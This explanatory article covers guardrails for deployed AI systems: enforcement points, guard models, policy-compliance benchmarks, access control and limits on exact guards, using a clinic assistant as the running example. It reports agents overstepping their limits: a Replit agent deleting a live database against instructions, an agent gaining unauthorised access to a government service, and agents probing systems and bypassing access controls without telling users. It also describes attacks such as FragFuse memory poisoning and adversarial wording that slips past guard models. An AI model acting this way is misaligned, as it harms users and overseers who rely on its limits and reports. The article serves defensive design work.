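# Guardrails for deployed AI systems: policy enforcement, risk scoring, retrieval constraints and predictive harm checks

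## What counts as a guardrail

In artificial intelligence, guardrails are checks and limits on what a deployed model can read, say and do. Most work on them concerns large language models, which generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and can also operate other software. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model often has little control over it. The company can still add software that checks the model's inputs and outputs and intervenes when it detects a problem.

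Guardrails are appealing partly for practical reasons. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* describes engineering teams that deploy a powerful general-purpose model under time pressure and put filters on top. The team can update the filters without retraining the model and use one set of filters for many products. The article warns against relying on guardrails alone, and Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who wrote it, work for an AI governance vendor.

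### The parts of a deployed system

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The rest of a product is ordinary software. A person types and reads in the *user interface*, such as a chat window or a phone app. The *system prompt* is a standing instruction, written by the product's operator, that the software sends to the model with each message. Many systems also fetch documents for the model to answer from, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. The model may also be able to make *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function, such as sending a message or changing a record. An AI system that takes actions through tools, usually over many steps, is an *agent*.

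Suppose a clinic runs an assistant for its patients. A patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets and, in the same message, asks to move Thursday's appointment to Friday. The request then passes through six places where a check can run.

1. The message reaches the clinic's software, which has not yet called the model. A check here can reject the message, or strip out an identity number that the patient has pasted in.
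2. The software searches the clinic's leaflets for passages on ibuprofen. A check can drop a leaflet that is out of date or that this patient has no right to see.
3. The software interprets the message before the model composes a reply. For certain subjects it can impose a fixed course on the conversation, so that a question about chest pain, say, always leads to the emergency number.
4. The model, working from the system prompt, the leaflets and the message, makes a tool call to change the appointment. It cannot touch the calendar itself: the clinic's software runs the function or declines to. A check can compare the owner of the appointment with the person who is logged in.
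5. The calendar returns a result, which goes back to the model as more text. This text also needs checking, because a tool's result may contain words that an outsider wrote, including instructions aimed at the model.
6. The model writes its answer. A last check can block the answer, rewrite it or hold it before it reaches the patient's screen.

Each of these is an *enforcement point*, a place where the software can stop a request, document, answer or action. Vendors divide the path differently. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of "rail": input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Execution rails trigger before and after the system invokes an action, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, so they cover both the fourth and fifth steps above. The main practical difference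 is that Microsoft's list has no separate point for retrieval. NVIDIA notes that input and output rails are the most common, which suggests that many systems have few or no guardrails between input and output.

A check at one point also covers less than a newcomer might expect. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in a chain of agents run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the clinic's assistant hands the appointment to a second, specialised agent, no input guardrail checks what that agent receives. Tool guardrails run only on the tools to which a developer has attached them. On Microsoft's platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail, so adding one can remove existing checks.

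OpenAI lets developers run an input check either before the main model starts or alongside it. Running them together saves time, but the model may already be working when the check flags a problem. OpenAI's guide therefore recommends running the check first when starting the model would be costly or risky.

### Three meanings of one word

Researchers who train models often use "guardrails" for the refusals that training produces. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that has no safety guardrails after its first phase of training, on vast amounts of uncurated text. A second phase, on curated examples that reflect human preferences and safety principles, creates them. Further training for a specialised task may then erode them. These guardrails exist only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that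 determine its output. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses the word the same way and begins its survey of behavioural guardrails with training methods.

In law and policy, "guardrail" usually means a duty on people. *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, is about who makes the rules for medical AI and who is accountable when it goes wrong. The Australian government used the word in the same sense in the Department of Industry's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, which consisted of ten "voluntary guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI.

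The Department of Industry's *The 10 guardrails* lists ten practices for organisations to adopt. An organisation that adopts them sets up an accountability process, manages risks, governs its data, and tests and monitors its systems. It keeps people able to intervene, tells users when they are dealing with AI, and lets those affected contest the outcome. It also shares information with suppliers and customers, keeps records and consults stakeholders. The standard created no new legal duties, and none of the ten guardrails could itself stop a message from reaching a patient. An organisation might well install a software check to meet the guardrail on human control, but it could meet several of the others by appointing people and writing documents.

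In October 2025, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* reduced the 2024 standard's ten guardrails to six "essential practices": decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The Department of Industry now labels the 2024 standard "no longer in use".

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government abandoned the mandatory guardrails it had proposed in a separate paper for AI in high-risk settings. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, told readers to expect continued reliance on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and copyright.

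The government changed course again on 10 November 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The plan includes compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, the most capable ones. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the plan as a response to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service for health statistics. These are also duties on companies, although the proposed security controls would presumably include some runtime checks.

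The remaining meaning is the one engineers use. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as a language model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. It runs after the model is deployed and works without access to the model's internal workings.

### How the engineering usage took hold

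*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) notes that guardrails build on earlier research that may not have used the term. Online platforms, for instance, already had automatic tools for moderating users' posts. Two publications from late 2023 did much to establish the current vocabulary, and later surveys repeatedly cite both.

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, October 2023) presented an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA. It distinguished "embedded" rails, which training builds into a model, from "programmable" rails, which a developer writes and which take effect at runtime. The toolkit acts as a proxy between the user and the model, applying rules that the developer writes in a special language, Colang. These rules are human-readable and can work with different models. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers to combine the two kinds of rail wherever possible,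 especially for safety.

Two months later Meta released Llama Guard, a *guard model*, which is a separate model that judges the main model's inputs, outputs or actions. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained why existing tools for moderating online content made poor "input/output guardrails". The tools did not distinguish what a user asks from what an AI system answers, even though a question about a crime should be judged differently from instructions for committing it. Each tool enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not retrain it for their own purposes because they could reach it only through an online interface. The tools also relied on small models.

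Meta trained Llama Guard, a language model with seven billion parameters, on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model receives a conversation, a written list of forbidden categories, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the system's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. Because the list is part of the input, an operator can replace it without retraining the model.

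Current papers still describe guardrails this way. *DT-Guard* (2026), which presents a newer guard model, calls them "runtime safety layers" for user inputs and model outputs, and cites Llama Guard as an example.

### A definition and some hard cases

From here on, a guardrail is a check or limit outside the model's own weights that can change a deployed AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. This is the engineering meaning, widened slightly to include simple limits as well as algorithms that assess content. Guardrails in this sense have a definite place in the software, so an operator can install one, move it, log its decisions and count its errors without altering the model. Trained refusals can also be measured, but they are part of the model, and an operator cannot move them to another one. Auditors and courts decide whether an organisation has met a duty.

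*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) draws the boundary differently. It separates "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from "external" ones, which limit what it is able to do. It counts classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as intrinsic, along with training, because neither gives a guarantee, and it cites work in which simple evasion beat six deployed guardrail systems. This difference in strength matters a good deal, but it seems more useful to keep both kinds under one name. A classifier and a hard limit can occupy the same enforcement point, where the operator chooses between them.

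A system prompt instruction such as "do not diagnose" is better described as a *policy*, a stated rule about which inputs, outputs or actions the operator allows, than as a guardrail. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) would count it as a guardrail, since that survey says guardrails work "usually by setting system prompts", and Rebedea and colleagues call prompting the most common way to add programmable rails. The instruction sits outside the model's weights and probably prevents many diagnoses, but nothing stops a diagnosis if the model produces one anyway. Compliance depends on the model's training, which a guardrail should back up. The instruction becomes part of a guardrail once another step reads each draft answer and holds back those that contain a diagnosis. That step may be another call to a language model with its own prompt, as in NeMo Guardrails' moderation checks in 2023, but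 ordinary software then acts on the verdict.

A disclaimer under every answer ("this is not medical advice") fails the test because it leaves the answer unchanged and relies on the reader to be careful. It could still help an organisation meet the sixth Australian guardrail, on informing users, which shows how much the two meanings of "guardrail" differ. A warning that *replaces* an answer is different, because a check has fired and the warning is its *fallback*. A fallback is what the system does when a check fires, which may be to refuse, rewrite the answer, ask for more information or hand over to a person.

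A spending limit is clearly a guardrail. If the clinic's assistant can order dressings, and the supplier's account rejects any order above 200 dollars, the limit changes what the system can do, whatever led the model to place the order. The limit counts even though the supplier set it before AI was involved. A cap on the cost of running the model would also count. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) noted that NeMo Guardrails lacked one at the time, so a simple request could cost much more than expected.

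The clinician who signs off each letter is the hardest of these cases, and the sources disagree. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes human oversight among runtime guardrails. OpenAI uses the word only for automatic checks and treats human review as a separate control, which pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the action. If the software cannot send a letter without a signature, that hold is a guardrail, though how well it works depends on how carefully the clinician reads. If the clinic merely instructs its staff to read each letter, and an unread letter can still go out, the review is a staff duty rather than a guardrail.

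Tools that only observe do not count as guardrails. Dong and colleagues include TruLens, a toolkit for evaluating model outputs, in their survey of guardrail software, but note that its design does not constrain inputs or outputs. Microsoft similarly lets a control on a model "annotate" content without blocking it. An annotation becomes part of a guardrail only when a later step acts on it.

### Four kinds of guardrail and two kinds of error

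Guardrails differ in what they examine and what makes them act. *Policy enforcement* compares a request, document, answer or action with a stated rule and stops what the rule forbids. *Risk scoring* assigns a number or grade for how likely or severe a harm is, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold. *Retrieval constraints* limit which documents the model receives and test whether those documents support its answer. A *predictive harm check* forecasts the consequences of an answer or action before it takes effect. One product can combine several of these. For example, Llama Guard takes a written policy as input, and the probability it assigns to its first word of output can serve as a risk score.

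All four can let through a forbidden input, output or action (a *miss*) or stop a permitted one (a *false block*). Rebedea and colleagues measured both errors for their toolkit's moderation rails, using equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. Without rails, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93 percent of the harmful requests, so most of the blocking came from the model's own training. With rails on both input and output, the system blocked close to 99 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the helpful ones. The rails therefore cut misses from about 7 percent to about 1 percent.

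These results are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why the two error rates need separate denominators. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would produce about twenty false blocks for every harmful request the system stopped.

A guardrail can miss harmful content because it never checked it, as well as because it classified it wrongly. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice attributes harmful content in tool calls to guardrails that weren't configured to scan them. A check can also fail to run. In a guardrails library that OpenAI offered in 2025, if a check crashed, for example because of a misspelt model name, the library by default treated it as having found nothing and let the request go ahead. The documentation called this the "fail-safe" mode. Developers could instead choose a stricter mode that raised an error, but then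 a broken check could stop permitted requests as well as forbidden ones.

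## Policy enforcement

Enforcing a policy requires a written rule, a judgement that a particular message, answer or action falls under the rule, and software that acts on the judgement in time. These three parts fail in different ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

### One rule, from the page to the screen

Suppose the clinic's assistant must "never tell a patient to change a dose".

A patient whose face swells after the first tablet of a new drug should stop taking it and get urgent help, but the rule as worded forbids the assistant to say so. It also seems to forbid passing on a change that the patient's own doctor made yesterday. A guardrail that applied this rule perfectly would still harm some patients, so the clinic has to rewrite the rule.

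Suppose a clinic's policy forbids its chatbot from advising patients to change their dose, and the chatbot drafts "most people your age do well on 5 mg" for a patient who takes 10 mg. The sentence contains no instruction, but many patients would read it as advice to halve the dose. A check that searches for phrases like "change your dose" will pass it, but may block "please don't change your dose without talking to your doctor", which the clinic wants patients to hear. Language models make subtler versions of this mistake. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could treat a claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it.

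A check that judges answers correctly may also finish too late or never run. If the screen shows the answer word by word as the model writes it, the patient may read the advice before the check finishes. Or the assistant may write no answer and change the dose in the prescription record through a tool call. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, a response that contains only tool calls skips the toolkit's checks on output text, so a check on answers would not run.

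Some guard models write out their reasoning before they label a message safe or unsafe, and the label can contradict the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then output "safe", and others that output "unsafe" after reasoning that supports allowing the message. The paper's training method reduced both faults. An operator who keeps the written reasoning as an audit trail should not assume that the label follows from it.

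### Code that runs before the model

The simplest mechanism is ordinary program code that examines every message before the model receives it. Hinge Health, a digital health company, builds its assistant for members this way, according to Agrawal (2026), in *Guardrails First*, a talk by the company's head of AI. On every turn the code runs first and handles three matters:

- **Emergencies.** If a member mentions self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an acute medical emergency, the code directs them to an emergency line. The model never receives the message.
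- **Identity.** Before the system touches a member's data, the code checks that the right person is logged in.
- **Routing.** The code sends the message to the right part of the system, such as clinical questions, technical support or exercise advice. A model can help to classify the message, but high-stakes cases follow a fixed route.

Most messages then go to the model, which cannot change the decisions already made. Agrawal's reason is that "what can never be wrong cannot be left to probability".

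Enforcing policy in code works better for identity checks than for emergencies. Code can determine whether a login is valid, but deciding whether "I can't do this any more" refers to suicide or to a knee exercise requires a judgement about language. Code can make that judgement only with a list of phrases, which misses unusual wording, or a trained classifier, which makes the check probabilistic again. Agrawal does not explain which of these Hinge Health uses and gives no figures for missed emergencies or false alarms. The design is still useful because it fixes what happens once the code has recognised an emergency, so no argument in the message can persuade the model to do something else.

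The clinic could enforce the dose rule by sending a pharmacist every message that mentions a drug and an amount. This would stop many harmless questions. It would also miss dose advice that the model gives unasked when answering a question about headaches, because the code checks only what the patient wrote.

Hinge Health also has automated judges score live conversations, which lets staff find failures but does not prevent them. The judges make mistakes too. In Agrawal's example, the assistant correctly says that the limit for caffeine is 400 milligrams a day for most adults and lower during pregnancy. The judge marks the answer as a fabrication because the assistant mentioned pregnancy without first asking about it.

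### Conversation rules chosen by similarity

NeMo Guardrails, the NVIDIA toolkit from 2023, lets a developer script parts of a conversation. For the dose rule, the developer would write some sample messages ("can I take two tablets instead of one?") under a label such as "ask to change dose". The developer would then write a *flow*, which fixes what happens when a message gets that label: the assistant refers the patient to a pharmacist. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes how the toolkit handles each new message:

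1. It searches for the five sample messages most similar to the new one. To do this it compares vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It puts the five samples and the conversation so far into a prompt, and a language model produces a label for the new message.
2. If a flow covers that label, the flow determines the next step. If none does, the toolkit retrieves the five most relevant flows, adds them to a prompt and has the language model predict the next step.
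3. If the next step is a reply, the toolkit retrieves similar sample replies and has the language model write one.

The flow is the only firm part of this process, and it takes effect only if the language model produces the right label. If a patient writes "ankles puffy again, so I'm going back to the old amount tonight", the model might label the message as being about swelling, and the dose flow would never start. More samples help. Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit on banking questions with 77 labels and found that it needed at least three samples per label to perform well. Some models also produced such varied labels that the developers recommended matching them by similarity rather than exact wording.

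NeMo Guardrails is popular partly because it is easy to add. In *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, Etikala (2026) starts with a bank's assistant that might explain cheque fraud or help a customer bake a chocolate cake, and puts the toolkit in front of it as a proxy, without changing the agent's code. Developers need to check which engine they are running, because IORails, one of the two listed in NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, checks inputs, outputs and tool calls but does not run conversation rules.

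### Guard models with fixed categories

A guard model can judge any text, so operators do not need to script conversations. But most guard models are trained to detect a particular list of harms, which may not cover what an operator's rules prohibit.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services on more than 100,000 examples based on real policies. The researchers extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Healthcare was not included. Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, and the researchers then had these turned into similar examples that complied with it.

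Performance depended heavily on the domain. Ten of the 19 guardrails missed more than half of the finance violations. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of them, presumably because it has no category for offenses like insider trading. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 55 to 60 percent of social media violations but only 3 percent of violations of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 86 percent of the finance violations and 55 percent of those in code generation.

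The models also performed unevenly within a domain. Kang and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score that falls both when a model misses violations and when it flags permitted content. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across models was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Llama Guard's average F1 on these rules rose from 0.29 to 0.61 over four versions, but its hate speech score fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth.

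Most of the errors were missed violations. On social media, 70 percent of what the models flagged broke a rule, but they caught only 48 percent of the violations. An operator who judged such a tool by complaints from blocked users would overestimate its performance, because those complaints don't reveal the violations it missed.

Guard models also read the text they judge, so an attacker can write text to mislead them. Kang and colleagues took violations that five of the strongest models had all caught and added wording designed to mislead the models. The altered versions got past WildGuard 20 percent of the time and past the larger Granite Guardian 93 percent.

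### Policies supplied at run time

When a guard model lacks a category, the natural fix is to give it the operator's rules along with the conversation, much as Llama Guard takes its list of categories as input. SafePyramid tests whether models can apply rules supplied this way.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built 1,000 conversations of about 13 turns each, covering ten subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. They paired each conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty. Together, the policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The model being tested has to list every rule the chatbot broke.

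- **Level 0** has about 16 independent rules per policy. Roughly half concern something that the conversation settles one way or the other. The rest are on the same topic but don't apply.
- **Level 1** adds exceptions and conditional requirements, for about 29 rules in total. A dose rule with an exception for allergic reactions would belong here.
- **Level 2** rewrites the policy in terms of a fictional framework with invented concepts, so that a model cannot fall back on what it already knows about safety. These policies average 33 rules.

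The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules. The last column instead gives a rate of disagreement, averaged over the levels. This rate is the number of wrongly listed and missed rules divided by the number of all rules that either the model or the answer key listed.

| Model, given the whole policy | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
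| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 | 21.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 | 23.3 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 | 29.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 | 33.5 |
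| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 36.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B (guard model) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B (guard model) | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 52.5 |

Zhang and colleagues call GPT-5.5 the best model because it leads on a score that gives credit for near misses, but Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at Levels 0 and 2.

Only two of the five guard models could output a list of rules. The researchers asked the other three about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already resolved, and then combined the answers.

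| Model, given one rule at a time | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 | 24.6 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 68.4 |

These scores understate how well the guardrails would work in practice. A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, so a guard model could miss one or two and still block the conversation. Exact matching matters more when the operator needs to know which rule was broken, for an appeal or an audit, or when different violations lead to different fallbacks. The answer key comes from a majority vote of three language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time, but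 with 16 or more labels per policy, occasional errors in the key would keep a flawless model well short of 100. Nobody has measured how well people do on the same task.

The drop at Level 2 is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the unfamiliar framework, but the Level 2 policies also contain more exceptions and many more conditional rules than those at Level 1. Level 1 seems the better guide to real policies, since few operators write theirs in invented vocabulary. The best model got about a third of Level 1 cases exactly right.

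The most useful result is probably that the larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 42 percent at Level 1 when it received one rule at a time, up from 2 percent. It could apply many of the rules but could not work out how they fitted together. An operator can do that part in advance by storing each rule with its exceptions, though this takes around 29 calls to the guard model instead of one. Longer reasoning also helped. It raised GPT-5.5's looser score at Level 2 by 14.5 points, although a patient waiting for a reply may not tolerate the delay. Newer models may do better at every level.

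### Permission checks on tool calls

When the model tries to act, the software can check the action itself, which is usually easier than checking prose. In NVIDIA's toolkit the checks run in this order:

1. If the request includes results from earlier tool calls, the software confirms that each result matches a call the model really made, carries the right name and is well formed. The ordinary checks on user input run at the same stage.
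2. The main model runs.
3. The software compares each tool call in the response with a list of permitted functions and confirms that the details supplied fit the function's declared format.
4. The output checks examine the text of the answer, if there is any.

When a check fires, the user gets a stock refusal or the calling program gets an error.

These checks are reliable but narrow. A call that sets a dose to 40 mg passes because it uses a permitted function and a valid number, even if the right dose is 10 mg or the record belongs to somebody else. The clinic needs further checks on who is asking and whose record it is. A better option is to leave the function for changing prescriptions off the list, so that the assistant cannot alter a dose in the record, whatever a patient or a malicious document persuades the model to attempt. The assistant can still tell a patient to change a dose,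 because software can exactly enforce the part of the original rule about records but not the part about language. Computer scientists have made this distinction precise with proofs. The same kind of permission check can also control which documents the model may fetch.

Organisations with many agents can put these checks in one place. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes enforcing them at a gateway that agents' tool calls pass through, so staff define each rule only once.

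### Enforcement as access control

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026), a researcher at IBM, argues for relying on permissions wherever possible. SheSays developers of AI systems have neglected the lessons of access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. One example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Because those instructions were only text in a prompt, they did not prevent the deletion, as a permission setting would have.

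The framework classifies each guardrail by how strict its rule is, how hard its enforcement is, and where it sits in the software. "An account balance must stay above zero" is a strict rule, whereas "don't flatter the user" is fuzzy, since researchers still disagree about what counts as flattery. Hard enforcement uses ordinary code that gives the same result every time, while soft enforcement depends on a model. Baracaldo's main advice is to use hard enforcement for every rule strict enough to allow it, and soft enforcement only for the rest.

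Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a strict rule into a prompt and hoping the model complies. The approach is tempting because any rule can be written into a prompt. The framework also warns against counting a model, its safety training and its prompt as several layers of defence, because a single model failure can defeat all of them.

Conventional access control uses separate components to hold the rules, decide whether a request breaks them, and carry out the decision, which correspond closely to rule, judgement and enforcement. This separation lets the clinic reword its dose rule without changing the application, or replace a poor guard model without rewriting the policy. The component that carries out decisions attaches to the application's enforcement points through connections in the code called *hooks*, which Linux has long used to let administrators plug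 in different security systems.

Baracaldo reports on FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless entries in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three guardrail systems for agents that use language models in their checks. Agents can also act dangerously when there is no attacker. Another study that Baracaldo cites exposed agents to simulated everyday errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7 percent of those runs, the agent did something dangerous, such as probing systems without authorisation or getting around access controls. More than half the time, it did not tell the user.

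All this makes a strong case against leaving strict rules to prompts, but it is less convincing as a general recipe, because code can repeat the same mistake every time it runs. Baracaldo's own example of a strict rule is to remove US social security numbers and names from text by pattern matching. This works reasonably well for social security numbers because they have a fixed format. Names have no fixed format, and a pattern that removes "Rose" or "Will" will also damage ordinary sentences that contain those words. In Conseca, a system reviewed in the framework, a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it strictly, even if the policy is bad.

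Conflicts between rules are the largest problem that Baracaldo leaves open. One rule may forbid an agent to send email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user threatens self-harm. Conventional systems settle such conflicts with a fixed order of precedence, such as prohibitions always overriding permissions. That works when both rules are written in a formal language. NeMo Guardrails in effect picks the rule by text similarity, which adds chance to a decision that should be predictable. No current method offers guarantees when a fuzzy rule about content conflicts with a strict rule about access.

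The clinic faces this problem as soon as it adds the rule "tell anyone with signs of a severe allergic reaction to stop the drug and call an ambulance". If prohibitions always take priority, the dose rule blocks advice that could save the patient, but if the exception takes priority, the assistant may tell patients with a mild rash to stop drugs they need. Hospitals have an established practice for medical records called "breaking the glass", which lets an emergency doctor open the chart of someone else's patient. But a hospital can verify that the doctor is on duty, while the assistant has to infer an allergic reaction from a patient's description. In SafePyramid, exceptions caused most of the Level 1 errors for most models, often because a model relied on one phrase that resembled the exception and overlooked context that ruled it out.

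Baracaldo also wants a single place where an operator can see every rule, and standard error codes for violations, like the web's "404" for a missing page. Current tools have neither, though some are improving. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, IORails now distinguishes a request that broke a rule from a check that failed to run.

### How far the rules can overrule a clinical model

Medical researchers have built systems across the whole range from soft to hard enforcement. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of systems that pair a language model with explicit medical knowledge, such as treatment guidelines, standard terminologies or networks of linked facts. It groups the systems by how strongly this knowledge controls the model's output.

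| Pattern | What the explicit knowledge does | Median gain over the study's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes the facts that the model extracts, without checking them | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Guides the model, usually through rules in its prompt | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Supplies relevant facts before the model answers | 26% |
| Iterative validation | Checks the answer and can reject it | 40% |

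In iterative validation, the model drafts an answer and a separate program compares it with the rules. If the program finds errors, it returns them to the model, which tries again. After a set number of failures, the system gives no answer. One such system, for diagnosing sleep disorders, was right 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent without the rules. Another blocked every attempt to extract patients' identities.

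Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that systems perform better when the rules have more authority over the model. This is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. Only 14 studies reported a comparison, and each used its own task, measure and baseline, so the medians reflect differences between problems as much as differences between designs. The review is also inconsistent about the quality of its evidence. All 21 studies are described in the text as having a high risk of bias, but 15 of them are listed in the ratings table as low risk. The review does suggest that rules in a prompt are worth having even though the model can ignore them.

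Strong rules can also do little for accuracy when they cover only part of the task, because an answer can follow every rule and still be wrong. A system for prescribing traditional Chinese medicine had constraints that prevented made-up output, but its F1 score was 0.26, only slightly above its baseline's 0.23.

Iterative validation is slow and expensive. These systems took between 2 and 88 seconds per query, and one study reported a hundredfold increase in cost. The rules also need constant work. Experts spent 18 months encoding the rules for one cancer-staging system, and in eight of the 21 studies the explicit knowledge had fallen behind current medical evidence. In seven, the software had trouble matching ordinary language to its formal terms. One liver disease system had no entry for "liver gunk", so it did not apply any relevant rules to that patient's case.

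## Which rules can be enforced without error

Better engineering would fix some enforcement failures. For example, the developers of the liver disease system could add "liver gunk" to its vocabulary. But no guardrail can enforce certain rules without error, however well it is built. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out which rules these are. Their technical report, published in November, contains a mathematical proof and a separate ethical argument about what follows from it.

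### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, so that every possible output is either forbidden or permitted, with no borderline cases. A guard is an algorithm that reads the user's prompt and the model's output and always reaches a verdict. It can have three properties:

- A *sound* guard blocks every forbidden output, so it has no misses.
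- A *permissive* guard passes every permitted output, so it has no false blocks.
- An *exact* guard is both sound and permissive.

A guard can be sound simply by blocking everything, or permissive simply by passing everything. A vendor's promise that its product never lets through a certain kind of content therefore means little unless the vendor also says what else the product blocks.

The theorem depends on whether the policy is *decidable*, which means that some algorithm can take any text and always finish, however long it takes, with a correct answer about whether the policy forbids it. If the model can produce any finite text, a policy has an exact guard if and only if it is decidable. Any guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive one passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

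The proof is short:

1. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is already an exact guard.
2. Now assume that someone has an exact guard, and pick any text. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so try every combination of prompt and random seed until the model produces the chosen text. This search always ends, because the model can produce anything.
3. Run the guard on that prompt and text. It blocks the text if and only if the policy forbids it. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.
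4. It follows that an undecidable policy has no exact guard. A guard for such a policy cannot even be wrong about just a thousand texts, because a programmer could store the right verdict for each of the thousand and so make the guard exact.

The proof does not depend on how the guard works, so it also applies to a guard that is a language model. Randomness does not help, because under an undecidable policy every randomised guard has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

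Most of the mathematics is old. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) showed that software that accepts or rejects a program before running it can enforce exactly the decidable policies. Amer and colleagues extend the idea to language models and ask which realistic rules are decidable.

### From banned phrases to effects on a reader

A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a simple program can read the text once from start to finish and report whether any of them occurs. The program can also take some context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it. The clinic could therefore ban the phrase "change your dose" without error, but the guard would still miss dose advice given in other words.

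Rules about truth are harder to enforce without error. A policy that forbids every false statement about whole numbers, and no true one, is undecidable if the statements can involve both addition and multiplication. An exact guard for this policy would let a computer list all the true statements by running the guard on each statement in turn and keeping those it passed. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that no computer can produce such a list. If the statements involve only addition, however, an algorithm can sort the true from the false.

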